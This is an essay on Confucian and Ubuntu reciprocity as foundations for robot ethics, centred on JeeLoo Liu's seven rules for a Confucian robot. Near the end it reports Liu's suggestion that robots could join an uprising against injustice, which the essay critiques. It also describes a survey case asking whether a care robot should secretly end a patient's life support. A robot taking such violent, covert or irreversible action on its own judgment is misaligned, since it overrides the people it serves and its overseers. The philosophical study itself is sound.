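# Confucian and Ubuntu Reciprocity as Foundations for Robot Ethics

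## The golden rule, Confucian zhong and shu, and Ubuntu

Robot ethics deals with how robots should behave and how people should treat them. Much of the field borrows from moral theories in which the same rule or calculation of benefit applies no matter who is acting or who is affected. Some philosophers and roboticists prefer to start from relationships. They draw mainly on Confucian ethics, which goes back to the Chinese teacher Confucius (Kongzi, around 500 BC), and on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which a human being becomes a person through other people. JeeLoo Liu has derived rules for a robot from the Confucian virtues of loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness, and Thaddeus Metz has argued from Ubuntu against machines that maximize utility. Much of this work concerns social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or companionship.

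Both traditions contain something very close to the golden rule, one of the most familiar moral rules that treat individuals as interchangeable. How they differ from it is less obvious than the contrast between "relational" and "individualist" ethics suggests.

### The rule and the trouble with it

The positive form of the golden rule is to treat others as you would want to be treated, and the negative form is not to do to others what you would not want done to you. The negative form, often thought of as Chinese, also appears in the Bible at Tobit 4:15, as Lippiello (2016) points out in *Measuring Human Relations*. Both forms rely on role reversal, which means testing an act by imagining oneself in the position of the person affected. Jeffrey (2015) argues in *The "Good" and "The Good Life"* that the choice between positive and negative wording still changes the substance of the rule.

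The negative form of the golden rule, "do not do to others what you would not want done to you", requires helping others only if failing to help counts as "doing" something to them. If leaving an injured stranger in a ditch counts, then anyone who would hate to be left there must help, and the negative and positive forms require nearly the same conduct. If only positive acts count, the negative form is far weaker, and a robot that does nothing satisfies it fully.

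The standard objection to both is that the agent projects their own wishes onto somebody else. George Bernard Shaw made this point in 1903 by reversing the golden rule. He said not to treat people as you would like them to treat you, because their tastes may be different. For example, a nurse who loves company sits down to chat with a patient who wants to sleep, and a nurse who hates fuss leaves a frightened patient alone.

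An obvious way to repair the golden rule is to imagine having the other person's wishes as well as their position. This stops people from projecting their own wishes onto others, but it doesn't answer an objection Kant raised in a footnote to the *Groundwork* (1785). A convicted criminal could appeal to the rule against the judge, who would not want to go to prison either. Some wishes ought not to count, and imagining oneself in another's place doesn't show which ones.

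What makes a formulation individualist, in the sense that matters here, is that any two people can swap places whatever their relation:

*A may do x to B only if A would accept x from B.*

The schema leaves out whether A is B's daughter, doctor or landlord. A careful user of the rule will still take such facts into account. A daughter who imagines being her mother, for example, will ask what she would then want from a daughter. But the relation serves only as information about what B is likely to want, not as a reason for owing B anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel dislikes the golden rule partly for this kind of reason. He prefers a passage from Mengzi (Mencius), a Confucian of the fourth century BC, in which small children love their parents without learning to, and people become good by extending that love to the rest of the world. Mengzi starts with somebody the agent already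 cares about, rather than with what the agent wants for themselves, as the golden rule does.

### The Confucian passages

The main source is the *Analects*, about 500 short sayings and conversations in twenty books. Scholars seriously disagree about how much of it goes back to Confucius. Van Norden (2002), in *The Dao of Kongzi*, reports estimates ranging from fifteen of the twenty books down to sixteen sayings.

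In *Analects* 15.24, the disciple Zigong asks for one word to guide a whole life. Confucius offers *shu*, reciprocity, and explains it with the negative golden rule: do not impose on others what you do not wish for yourself. He repeats the rule in 12.2 when answering a question about *ren*, humaneness, the central Confucian virtue. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. In 5.12, when Zigong says that he does not want others to impose on him and would like not to impose on them, Confucius tells him he has not yet reached that point.

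That exchange counts against reading shu as an ordinary rule, since Zigong understands the rule and can state it but lacks the character to live by it. The sinologist David Nivison concluded that the Confucian golden rule is a maxim for cultivating kindness in oneself, and that it describes a virtue in people more than the correctness of acts. Lippiello (2010), in *A Confucian Adage for Life*, agrees. If they are right, the rule is poorly suited to checking a robot's acts one by one.

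A positive version is in 6.30. People of *ren* who want to get established help others to get established, and when they want to succeed, they help others to succeed. Confucius adds that the method is to draw an analogy from what is near at hand. The passage that has caused most of the difficulty is 4.15, in which Confucius tells the disciple Zengzi that a single thread binds his teaching together, and leaves the room. When the other disciples ask what he meant, Zengzi answers that the Master's Way is *zhong* and *shu* and nothing more. Dictionaries usually translate *zhong* as "loyalty".

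Section 13 of the *Zhongyong* (*The Mean*), a text traditionally ascribed to Confucius's grandson Zisi, adds roles to the rule. There Confucius restates the negative rule and admits that he has failed to serve his father as he would have his son serve him, and likewise with his ruler, his elder brother and his friends. Translators differ on how much reversal of roles there is in the Chinese. The translation that Lippiello quotes has only "what is expected of a son", which is a duty attached to a role, with no swapping of places. James Legge's Victorian translation has the full reversal, and Lippiello's own gloss also includes it: behave toward superiors as you would have your subordinates behave toward you.

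On the reversing translation the schema becomes:

*A, who stands in role r to B, owes B what A wants from whoever stands in role r to A.*

This test involves three people, a man, his father and his son, whereas the individualist test involved two. The man doesn't have to imagine himself in his father's place. He treats his father as he wants his son to treat him. Friendship is an exception because friends stand in the same role to each other, so for them the test reduces to the ordinary golden rule. A related Confucian text, the *Great Learning*, applies the test in both directions and calls it the "measuring square". It tells people not to treat their inferiors in ways they dislike in their superiors, and not to serve their superiors in ways they dislike in their inferiors.

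This test improves on plain reversal because an official in the middle of a hierarchy experiences rough handling from above and does not have to guess how it feels. That weakens the projection objection but does not eliminate it, since an official who likes harsh discipline will pass it down with a clear conscience. The test's drawback is that it takes the hierarchy as given. It can help a person work out how to behave at a given rank, but not whether the hierarchy should exist.

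### What zhong and shu might mean

Confucius said that a single thread ran through his teaching, but Zengzi identified it as two things, zhong and shu. Feng Youlan, the twentieth-century historian of Chinese philosophy, explained this by reading shu as the negative golden rule and zhong as the positive one, two sides of one principle. Lippiello finds this explanation too neat. Feng takes his two formulas from Analects 12.2 and 6.30, and neither passage mentions zhong or shu. Also, if the two terms differed only in wording, one of them would be redundant.

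In a 1979 essay, Herbert Fingarette addressed the problem of projection by reading shu as imagining being the other person and seeing the situation through their eyes, rather than imagining oneself in their situation. He recognized the danger that whoever fully enters another person's point of view may end up endorsing that person's worst desires. He therefore made shu include a judgment about what is right, and he made zhong a commitment that stands above personal inclination, comparable to the love of God in the first of Jesus's two great commandments. This comparison is the weak part of his account. Lippiello objects that no deity figures in the Confucian rule, and Nivison objects that people in these texts show loyalty mainly to other people and not to principles.

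In Nivison's own reading, shu is normally directed toward subordinates, and zhong toward superiors or equals. Under zhong, people hold themselves to at least the standard they would expect from the other person if their positions were reversed, disregarding their own feelings if necessary. Shu is softer and allows a superior to bend or suspend a rule out of consideration for a subordinate. There is decent evidence for this reading. The verb for "do" in the negative rule usually describes acts toward subordinates or peers, and in 3.19 Confucius has rulers employing ministers with ritual propriety and ministers serving rulers with zhong. Philip Ivanhoe takes zhong to mean doing one's duty in service to others, which is still strict but does not by itself tie zhong to rank.

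Winnie Sung reaches a quite different conclusion in a chapter of Ames and Hershock's *Confucianisms for a Changing World Cultural Order* (2018), after examining the sixteen passages of the *Analects* that contain the word zhong. Sung concludes that zhong is a sincere concern for another person's good, expressed mostly through advice, including unwelcome advice. In 13.19 Confucius recommends being zhong in dealings with people, without restricting which people. In 1.4 Zengzi asks himself every day whether he has failed to be zhong when planning on someone's behalf. About a third of the passages concern speech. In 14.7 Confucius asks how anyone could be zhong toward a person without correcting them, and in 12.23 he advises giving friends zhong advice and stopping if they will not listen.

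Zhong requires honesty and careful thought about what would actually help, but it does not require being right. If everyone where a woman comes from believes that new mothers must stay in bed for a year, she is zhong in recommending this to a friend, provided she sincerely thinks it healthy. A woman who steers a friend away from a job because she wants it herself is not zhong, even if the friend turns out to be better off.

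Van Norden argues that the search for a master principle starts from an unreliable passage, 4.15, which he considers a later insertion. It has the only vocative use of the particle *hu* in the *Analects*, generations of scholars have failed to agree on its syntax, and it seems to recycle a phrase that makes good sense in 15.3 but very little here. The story is also odd, because Confucius gives a riddle to Zengzi, a junior disciple described as "stupid" in 11.18, and leaves without checking that he understood. Van Norden holds that everywhere else zhong is simply loyalty, one virtue among several, and that Confucius had no master principle. He cites 11.22, where Confucius gives two disciples opposite answers to the same question because one is reckless and the other overcautious.

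The case for an insertion looks strong, and it weakens the claim that Confucius reduced his own ethics to two principles. It matters much less to someone who simply finds the two principles useful. Van Norden and Sung cannot both be right about the meaning of zhong, and Analects 13.19 and 1.4 seem to favour Sung, because loyalty would be a strange thing to owe to people in general.

These interpretations would lead a robot to behave differently. Under Nivison's reading of zhong, it would be strict with itself in serving whoever ranks above it. Under Sung's, it would tell its owner unwelcome things for the owner's good. If Van Norden is right, a robot would need a list of virtues and a great deal of judgment about cases, because there is no two-line code to program.

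None of these readings equates *zhong* with plain obedience, however. Lippiello, drawing on Yuri Pines's history of the term, describes ministers of the Chunqiu period (770–453 BC) who owed their loyalty to the state and could defy the ruler for its sake. In *Analects* 11.24, Confucius's "great minister" serves according to the Way and stops serving when he cannot. Confucians also recognize a duty to remonstrate, or object, when a friend, parent or superior does or proposes something wrong. The classics leave the extent of this duty unclear. In 4.18, Confucius advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents. Most translators have the child give way if the parents will not listen, but the line is ambiguous and a minority have the child persist, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Chinese Ethics*. Xunzi, a later Confucian, ranked following what is right above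 following one's father.

### Ren, li and the ethics of roles

In the *Analects*, *ren* sometimes means caring for people (12.22), as one virtue among others, and sometimes means the whole of moral excellence. It includes helping others to become good, so it goes further than *shu*, which a person can practise by refraining from acts they would not want done to them. *Li*, ritual propriety, ranges from funerals and court protocol to greeting a neighbour or serving food to a parent. People learn and show the virtues through these shared forms.

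Scholars have also long puzzled over how closely li and ren are connected. In Analects 9.3, Confucius accepts a cheap silk cap in place of the traditional linen one, but refuses the new fashion of bowing to the ruler only after climbing the steps, apparently because it looks presumptuous. This suggests that the forms can change if they still express the right attitude. In 12.1, on the usual translation, he comes close to identifying ren with observing the rites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to reconcile the passages. Kwong-loi Shun suggests that people need some set of conventions to express respect, so a community's li partly make up ren there. Other communities have different conventions, and any community can revise its own piece by piece. Chenyang Li compares li to grammar, which a speaker needs in order to master a language but which is only part of the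 language.

Roles also bring partiality. In *Analects* 13.18, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. The Mohists, an early rival school, admired impartiality. *Contesting Ren in Classical Chinese Philosophy* retells their story of Fu Tun, a Mohist leader who put his son to death to uphold a principle. Ancient China evidently had its own impartial ethics, so contrasting a relational East with an individualist West misrepresents it.

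Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames have developed the most ambitious modern theory to come out of this material. Role ethics is the view that moral duties arise from the roles people hold in particular relationships. In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont and Ames (2016) add that there is no free-standing individual underneath those roles. They argue that nobody lives alone, and that roles such as son, teacher or neighbour are the specific forms that living together takes. These roles also guide conduct, because one can be a good or a bad teacher. Rosemont has written that once we list all of a person's roles and relations, nothing is left from which to make an autonomous self. Their motive is partly political, because they blame the idea of the autonomous individual for giving libertarians a moral defence of inequality.

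Other scholars put virtues before roles, and Connolly's *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* sets out the dispute. Ivanhoe holds that ren makes someone a better ruler, teacher and friend, and that roles matter because they give people somewhere to practise it. Rosemont holds that ren may differ substantially from one role to the next, and that ethics is about interactions between particular people at a particular time. A designer who followed Ivanhoe would presumably give a robot the same dispositions for every job, whereas one who followed Rosemont would write role norms, which are rules stating what someone in a given role must, may or must not do toward someone in a matching role.

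Rosemont and Ames present role ethics as classical Confucian philosophy "suitably modified for our modern sensibilities", and Rosemont once said that he could retitle one of his books as a creative misreading of the early texts. *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, says that the two men have both historical and constructive aims and that the line between these gets blurry. Their insistence on how different Confucius is from Western theorists is also partly strategic, a response to scholars who kept noting what he lacked by comparison with Aristotle. *Confucianism, Buddhism, and Virtue Ethics*, which is less sympathetic, describes role ethics as a new and "broadly Confucian" approach. The pedigree is not very important to a designer, since a reconstruction may be a perfectly good theory, but if role ethics is a reconstruction, nobody can cite two and a half thousand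 years of Confucian practice as evidence that it works.

*Role Ethics and Criticism* raises a more practical worry about a "simple role ethics", in which doing well in a role means being like the others who hold it. On that version, a harsh father among harsh fathers would have nothing to correct. Confucians can reply that when Confucius says in *Analects* 12.11 that rulers should be rulers and fathers fathers, he uses the words in what Van Norden calls a "thick" sense, with a standard of conduct built in. Mengzi defends the killing of the tyrant Zhou in this way, arguing that a man so cruel was no longer a ruler, so nobody killed a ruler. This reply rules out simple role ethics, but someone then has to explain where the standard comes from, since it can't come from how people actually play the role.

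### Ubuntu and becoming a person

*Ubuntu* is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that roughly means "humanity" or "humaneness". Its best-known maxim is the Zulu *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The word also appears in the closing passage of South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, which concerns reconciliation after apartheid.

Read as a description, the Ubuntu maxim means only that nobody grows up alone. The ethical reading is the much stronger claim that a human being becomes more of a person by living well with others, and less of one by living badly with them. Philosophers call this relational personhood.

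*Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), by the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, is the classic statement of this view, and the debate about Ubuntu has drawn on West African material ever since. Menkiti rejects the idea that a feature such as reason, will or memory makes a human being a person. In his account, a newborn is not yet a person in the full sense. The community takes the child in through naming and later through initiation, and the child takes on obligations while growing up. Personhood comes by degrees, generally with age, and an individual can fail to achieve it. As evidence, Menkiti points out that English speakers can refer to a baby as "it", and that in traditional African societies a small child's funeral is brief while an elder's is elaborate.

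Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought that this went too far. In *Person and Community in African Thought* (1992), and later in *Tradition and Modernity* (1997), he defended what he called moderate communitarianism. The argument from pronouns is weak, and when Akan speakers in Ghana say that someone "is not a person", they are condemning his conduct, not denying him the status that every human being has. For Gyekye, a human being is a person from the beginning, and only moral achievement comes in degrees. He also insisted that individuals can stand back from their community's values and sometimes reject them, and he left room for individual rights.

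His worry is understandable. If someone's degree of personhood determined how much their treatment matters, the treatment of infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities would matter very little. Moral standing, which means being the kind of thing whose treatment matters morally for its own sake, should therefore not depend on personhood in Menkiti's sense. Gyekye's distinction is one way to separate the two.

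Kwasi Wiredu, also from Ghana, defends a version of the golden rule, which makes it hard to present African ethics as the alternative to it. In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996) he calls his principle sympathetic impartiality. A person shows due concern for other people's interests if she can imagine herself in their position and welcome the effect of her conduct on them. This role reversal works between any two people. Wiredu thinks no human society could hold together without some such principle, and he finds it in Akan sayings, including one about how readily people treat a thing stuck in a neighbour's flesh as though it were stuck in wood.

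Wiredu, who was not an individualist, describes an Akan society in which obligations of kinship extend from the household to the lineage and beyond, alongside a principle that applies to everyone. Confucius also states a general principle, at least in Analects 15.24, where the "others" on whom one should not impose are not identified by role. Relational traditions therefore should not be expected to lack the golden rule. They differ from other traditions in also containing duties that would never follow from simply imagining oneself in another's place and, in Menkiti's case, a theory of who is a person.

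### Three things a foundation might settle

Someone who bases robot ethics on Confucian or Ubuntu ethics may be asking how a robot should act, how people should treat it, or whether it should fill a given social role at all, such as nurse or child's companion. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one may leave the others open. Suppose a man buys a robot to look after his elderly father. The robot may behave impeccably, objecting politely whenever the father skips his pills, and the family may treat it courteously. A Confucian could still think the son should not have handed over the job, since in *Analects* 2.8 the expression on a child's face matters, and taking on the work is not enough to make the child filial.

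The golden rule is more useful for some questions in robot ethics than for others. Applying it to one's own acts starts from what one wants, which creates a problem for robots that human agents do not have. Unless the robot wants something, a designer has to supply the wishes, and the robot then projects the designer's wishes onto others. The *Zhongyong* version has the same problem, because a robot has no son whose service it hopes for. The rule can guide how people treat robots only if robots have wishes. It gives almost no help in deciding what social places robots should have, because it takes the two parties' existing positions as given.

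Role ethics is much stronger on who may take another's place, since a theory of what a son or a nurse owes largely settles who may stand in for one. Ubuntu bears most directly on how others should be treated, but its implications for machines depend on which interpreter one follows. Menkiti holds that personhood comes from taking part in a community, so it is at least worth asking whether a machine could take part. For Gyekye, personhood comes with being human, which seems to rule machines out from the start.

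## JeeLoo Liu's seven rules for a Confucian robot

JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, has condensed Confucian ethics into a short list of rules for robots. She presented a first version at a conference in Hong Kong in October 2017. A 2018 Chinese translation drew objections from philosophers in China, and a longer version came out as a book chapter in 2023. Liu wrote the rules for artificial moral agents, meaning machines that would make their own ethical decisions in situations their programmers had not foreseen, but she leaves the algorithms to others.

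### From three rules to seven

*Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) quotes the three rules that Liu drew from *zhong*, *shu* and *ren* in 2017. In *Confucian robotic ethics* (2023), Liu keeps the wording of all three and adds four rules between the second and the third.

| Rule | What the robot must do | Source virtue | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 | Fulfil its assigned role | *Zhong*, loyalty | "First and foremost" |
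| CR2 | Avoid causing people the greatest displeasure, or what they least prefer, when it has other options | *Shu*, reciprocity | Below CR1, above the duty to help in CR7 |
| CR3 | Speak and act in a trustworthy way | *Xin*, trustworthiness | Below CR1, otherwise unranked |
| CR4 | Assess each situation flexibly and decide what suits it best | *Yi*, righteousness | Below CR1, otherwise unranked |
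| CR5 | Be humble in manner and speech | *Gong*, humility | Below CR1, otherwise unranked |
| CR6 | Respect its task and the person it is dealing with | *Jing*, respectfulness | Below CR1, otherwise unranked |
| CR7 | Help people who are trying to become morally better, and refuse to help with immoral projects | *Ren*, humaneness | The duty to help gives way to CR1 and CR2 |

Liu doesn't fully work the new rules into the old ranking. CR7 still gives way only to CR1 and CR2, which were once the only other rules, so it is unclear whether a robot may mislead a man about his drinking to help him quit. CR3 doesn't settle the matter, because Liu deliberately avoids a ban on lying. She thinks a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice, and she wants the robot to learn from a databank of what trustworthy people have done in many contexts, though she admits that building one would be daunting. CR5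 and CR6 are mostly about manners, and rule out robots that swear or behave in a flippant, dismissive or defiant way.

Liu arrives at her rules after rejecting three alternatives. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. It gives no guidance when someone will be hurt whatever the robot does. Alan Winfield and colleagues tested a similar rule on real robots in 2014. When two other robots, standing in for humans, headed for a hole, the rescuer took so long to decide in almost half the trials that both fell in. A Kantian robot, which had to check whether its choice could be a law for all robots, might also be unable to decide. A utilitarian robot would act, but it would have none of the inhibitions that stop most people from sacrificing someone for a greater total benefit. Liu therefore wants one rule that tells a robot when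 it is responsible for acting, and another that makes it reluctant to hurt anyone.

Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, which is a surprising omission from a Confucian list. She thinks it belongs to natural human families, and that living with a family does not make a robot a member of it. She also describes it as a narrow, one-way devotion from child to parent, made up of virtues already on the list, such as loyalty and respectfulness. Her most practical reason is that a robot's nearest equivalent to a parent is its designer, and a robot devoted exclusively to its designer could be very dangerous to everyone else.

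That last reason is a good one, but the omission has a drawback. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, cites *Analects* 1.2, where filial piety and respect for elder brothers are the root of *ren*, and points out that a father also has duties to his son. Without the family, CR1 is the only one of the seven rules that depends on the robot's particular place among people. The others apply to human beings in general, much as Asimov's laws do.

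### From loyalty to an assigned role

Liu takes *zhong* to be loyalty to one's own role, which she explains as doing what one is supposed to do. She cites *Analects* 13.19, on being *zhong* in dealings with others, whether friends or strangers. The passage gives her reading little support, because one shares no particular role with strangers.

Liu has better evidence in *Analects* 8.14, which advises people not to meddle in the business of an office they do not hold, and in a line from the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, that ranks keeping to one's station above guarding the Way. The philosopher Kam-por Yu explained the line to her by saying that the Way depends on many people each doing their own part.

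Liu derives CR1 from this. She concedes that it looks trivial, since any machine exists to do some task, but its real use is to keep a powerful machine from doing anything else. A health-care robot looks after its patient. It doesn't judge whether the patient's life is worth preserving, or help with euthanasia if the patient wants it. Liu thinks it would be a mistake to build the "universal robot" of *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot".

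This is a sensible safety measure, but it omits part of what Liu finds in *zhong*, which is that a loyal minister offers the ruler counsel and does not obey blindly. CR1 contains no duty of counsel unless the assigned role includes one. The word "assigned" is a larger problem. A Confucian son learns what he owes as a son from shared forms of conduct that predate him, whereas a robot gets its role from whoever sets it up. Suppose a debt collector gives a robot the job of frightening people into paying. CR2 and CR7 both count against the job, but CR1 comes before both. Liu could answer that a social role is also a moral assignment, so terrorizing debtors was never a proper role. That is a good Confucian answer, but it needs a standard for proper roles, which CR1 doesn't contain.

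### From reciprocity to a scale of preferences

Liu prefers the negative form of the golden rule, which Confucius uses to explain *shu*, to the positive one because people agree more about what they don't want than about what they do. Hardly anyone wants to be humiliated, robbed or injured, while tastes in company and conversation vary widely. The negative rule also doesn't justify imposing on others whatever treatment one enjoys.

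When a machine is unsure what people want, leaving them alone is often the safer mistake, so Liu's preference for the negative rule makes sense. But the agreement she relies on is strongest for gross harms and weaker for lesser ones. Some patients dread pain most, and others dread sedation. A carer who dreads sedation and faithfully applies the negative rule will leave the first kind of patient in pain.

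Positive or negative, the rule needs an agent with wishes, and Liu accepts that robots have none. Her solution is to program a scale of human preferences into the robot. She takes the form of it from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 described a machine with a preference function. Putnam's machine has a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked. It can learn from experience, and it has "pain sensors" that signal damage and whose signals get a high negative value. Liu's robot would attach a negative value to harm done to people as well as to its own damage. It could then compare the acts open to it and reject any that would bring people what they least want, provided it had an alternative. As a schema, CR2 becomes:

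*A robot may not do x to B if x is among the things people least want and the robot has another option.*

In the ordinary golden rule, what A may do to B depends on what A would accept. Liu's schema does not refer to what the robot would accept. The robot does assign a negative value to its own damage, but if it reasoned from its own case, it would spare people collisions and overheating and have no reason not to humiliate them. The rule protects people properly only when the robot uses the human scale, and it is then a rule against harm, defined as what people most dislike, rather than a rule of reciprocity. Liu comes close to granting this when she compares CR2 to Asimov's First Law and recommends CR2 as more flexible.

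Liu's scale seems to be one of human preferences in general. If a robot applied it to a patient with unusual fears, the old problem of projection would return, with the robot projecting an average person's wishes instead of its own. Fingarette's reading of *shu* as seeing through the other person's eyes might justify the name if the robot consulted the wishes of the particular patient in front of it.

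Liu also applies CR2 much more strictly than its wording requires. Literally, it forbids only the worst things, so a robot that nags people and wastes their time complies with it. In her applications, however, the robot must never harm a person by choice, cause pain without due cause, or take away a prized possession unless something overrides the objection. A preference scale can determine what counts as "due cause" only after somebody has decided how much pain a given benefit justifies.

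*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), a Japanese-language overview of AI ethics research in China, describes Wu Tongli's broader complaint about the 2018 translation. Wu argued that all three virtues concern a person's shifting relations with a community, and that Liu had reduced *zhong* to faithfulness to a role, *shu* to a list of forbidden acts, and *ren* to a duty to ask permission before doing good, plus a ban on assisting evil. Wu seems right about *shu*. The charge is less damaging for *zhong*, because Liu's version at least keeps the idea of a role.

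### The trolley, the footbridge and the car

Liu applies her rules to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a robot pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. If the robot is the driver or a railway worker, its role includes limiting the harm, so under CR1 it pulls the lever. A robot that is passing by has no such duty, so under CR2 it prefers inaction, and the five die. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Liu holds that no Confucian robot would do that, whatever its role.

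Most people say they would divert the trolley, but the passing robot would not. Liu accepts this difference and wants machines to choose inaction when both action and inaction will hurt people.

Liu's verdict on the footbridge does not follow from the rules as easily as she suggests. Her robot on the bridge is a railway safety inspector, so it is a railway worker too. If a railway worker's duty to limit harm outranks CR2 at the lever, it ought to outrank CR2 on the bridge, where the numbers are the same, and the inspector should push. Liu could say that working the switches is part of a railway job and throwing people off bridges is not. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on what they already believe about railway jobs, and CR1 adds only the instruction to act on that belief.

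In her third case, a school bus has lost control and is about to hit a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. The car could swerve into the median, but that would risk its driver's life. Liu says its role is to keep its driver safe, so it should stay on course, and it should not drive into a tree to save a group of pedestrians either. Earlier in the chapter, she cites surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, published in 2016. Participants thought cars that minimize casualties were the most moral, but preferred that their own cars protect the people inside. Those answers are good evidence about which cars will sell, but they don't show that a car's role is limited to protecting its occupants.

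The car case is also hard to reconcile with the trolley case, because the trolley driver's duty extends to everybody on the tracks while the car's covers only its occupant, and CR1 doesn't explain the difference. A human chauffeur has duties to other road users as well as to the passenger. If a self-driving car's role includes the same duties, CR1 might well require it to swerve. Wu objected, according to 侯, that a car might reasonably put a child or a pregnant pedestrian ahead of its own passengers, and that cases this abstract leave out the facts that matter. The more basic problem is that the answer depends on the car's job description, and "ensure safe driving for its driver" is only one of several that a manufacturer, a regulator or a pedestrian might write.

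### Conflicts inside the list

Fang Xudong, the other Chinese critic whom 侯 discusses, argued that a robot that put its role first would become morally indifferent. Such indifference clashes with Mengzi's famous claim that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. If a gardening robot were the only one near the well, CR1 would give it no duty to the child, and CR2 would only restrain it from doing harm. CR7 would not apply, because it covers only help with moral improvement that somebody has requested. Only CR4 could lead the robot to rescue the child, on the ground that rescue is plainly appropriate. The 2017 list had no CR4, so Fang's objection was stronger against that version.

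Liu limits CR7 because she does not want robots deciding for themselves what is good for people. Yet she calls *ren* the most essential feature to build into a robot, while ranking the duty to help below both the robot's role and the avoidance of harm. In *Analects* 4.5, the exemplary person does not abandon *ren* even for the length of a meal. Zhu and colleagues give moral improvement more weight than Liu does, suggesting that for Confucius a social robot that could not help people become better would not be worth having as a companion. Liu's ranking is easier to defend as engineering than as Confucianism, because a powerful robot designed to improve people would be alarming without a higher rule to restrain it.

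CR4 is an odd rule to include in a list, because Liu concludes from it that no universal principle fits every situation. She bases it on *Analects* 4.10, where the exemplary person is not for or against anything absolutely and simply does what is right. If CR4 allows a robot to set the other rules aside, the whole list reduces to "do what is appropriate", which gives a designer little guidance. If it applies only where the other rules give no answer, it is a minor supplement and hardly the virtue she describes as almost interchangeable with morality. Liu would probably reply that her rules stand for character traits. She favours a hybrid design, in which the robot starts with certain traits and refines them by learning from what virtuous people have done. This partly answers Wu's charge that she believed a complete set of rules could keep robots out of moral danger, but someone still has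 to decide whose conduct goes into the databank the robot learns from.

Liu's most startling suggestion is that robots with "the appropriate role assignment" and the right preference ordering could conceivably join an uprising against injustice and abuse. Liu reasons that CR2 works from a scale of preferences, on which radical injustice might rank as worse than the possibility of physical harm. CR1 makes this somewhat less alarming, since a nursing robot would have no role in the fighting. But it also makes things worse, because the robots that did take part would be those whose makers had given them such a role, and the makers would also have set the scale that defined injustice for them.

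The passage also weakens one of Liu's main arguments for CR2, that it prevents robots from intentionally sacrificing a person for a greater good. A robot that may decide injury is a lesser evil than injustice is making the kind of trade-off she feared from utilitarian machines. She could keep the safeguard by always ranking physical harm as the worst evil, but then she would lose the flexibility that was supposed to make CR2 better than Asimov's law.

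### "Not a vessel"

Some Confucians would reject the whole project. In *Analects* 2.12, Confucius says that the exemplary person, the *junzi*, is not a vessel, meaning an implement with a limited use. A robot seems to be such an implement. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, says that many Confucian scholars therefore consider a Confucian machine a contradiction in terms. People acquire *ren* and the other virtues by living in particular relationships and working on themselves over time. A program that merely outputs good behaviour has done neither, so it only appears virtuous.

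Seok replies that this objection applies to one way of building a machine, in which programmers formalize moral rules and install them from the top down. He proposes working from the bottom up. Designers would give a system a social role and let it learn to distinguish its relationships with different people. It would then develop suitable dispositions as it acted as their friend, adviser or companion. He contrasts this with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which he says typically treated their users as generic and anonymous in 2024. He grants that perfect Confucian virtue would be very hard to achieve in a machine, and he leaves open whether a computer could have the Confucian heart-mind, which feels as well as thinks.

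This is a fair answer to the complaint about programming, but a much weaker one to the complaint that a robot is a tool. Even if a companion robot has learned its manners through years of practice, it is still a product that somebody sells for a purpose. Chinese philosophers did not separate thought from the body and its emotions, and Di Toro asks whether anything without feeling could have empathy. Fang had argued that if Liu's robots may never act on their own judgment, their makers will have to keep the robots' intelligence very low, and the result will be an ordinary machine.

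Seok's defence is awkward for Liu because most of her rules are top-down, even though she adds learning to them. CR1 makes matters worse by deliberately confining each robot to a single function, whereas Confucius says that the superior person, the *junzi*, is not a vessel. Liu might reply that her robots only need to behave well and need not be *junzi*. But her stated reason for choosing Confucian virtues over, say, Aristotle's is that Confucian ethics aims to produce "superior" people, and she wants robots to be morally better than humans.

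### Asking people what robots should do

The classics don't say how a robot should rank its virtues when they conflict. In March 2022, Liu and Yu Bai, a computer engineer at the same university, opened an online survey to ask the public. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, a notice on a blog about Chinese philosophy, Liu said she was interested in conflicts between loyalty and humaneness, honesty and loyalty, and obedience and righteousness.

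The questionnaire, California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, has four sets of fifteen cases about assisted suicide, lying, whom to rescue first, and whether a disaster robot should obey an immoral order. In one case, an 83-year-old woman is in a vegetative state after a stroke. She had often told her care robot that she would never want to be kept alive on a ventilator, but her family will not let her die, and respondents decide whether the robot should secretly end her life support. In another, a bad-tempered woman of 94 lies unconscious after a fall, and her children tell the robot to leave her alone and let nature take its course.

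Liu's rules appear to settle the first case, because she says that helping with euthanasia is outside a health-care robot's role. The second case is less clear, because the children bought the robot and it reports emergencies to them, which suggests that it works for them, but they bought it to look after their mother. Her rules probably favour calling for help, since CR7 requires the robot to refuse to assist with immoral projects.

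California State University, Fullerton explains on the project's website that "human in the loop" here means that human judgments go into the data from which robots learn. The phrase often means that a person supervises a machine's decisions, but in some of the disaster cases the robot acts on its own because there is no time to wait for supervision.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*, Liu (2022) presented part of the survey's results on the virtues people want in a care robot and argued that Confucian virtue ethics can respond to those expectations. In passages that Di Toro quotes, Liu rejects care robots that maximize social utility without regard to kindness, justice or personal relationships. She proposes instead that programmers create an environment in which a machine learns to act in ethically permissible ways. This proposal moves her somewhat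 away from the list of rules and toward the kind of training that Seok recommends.

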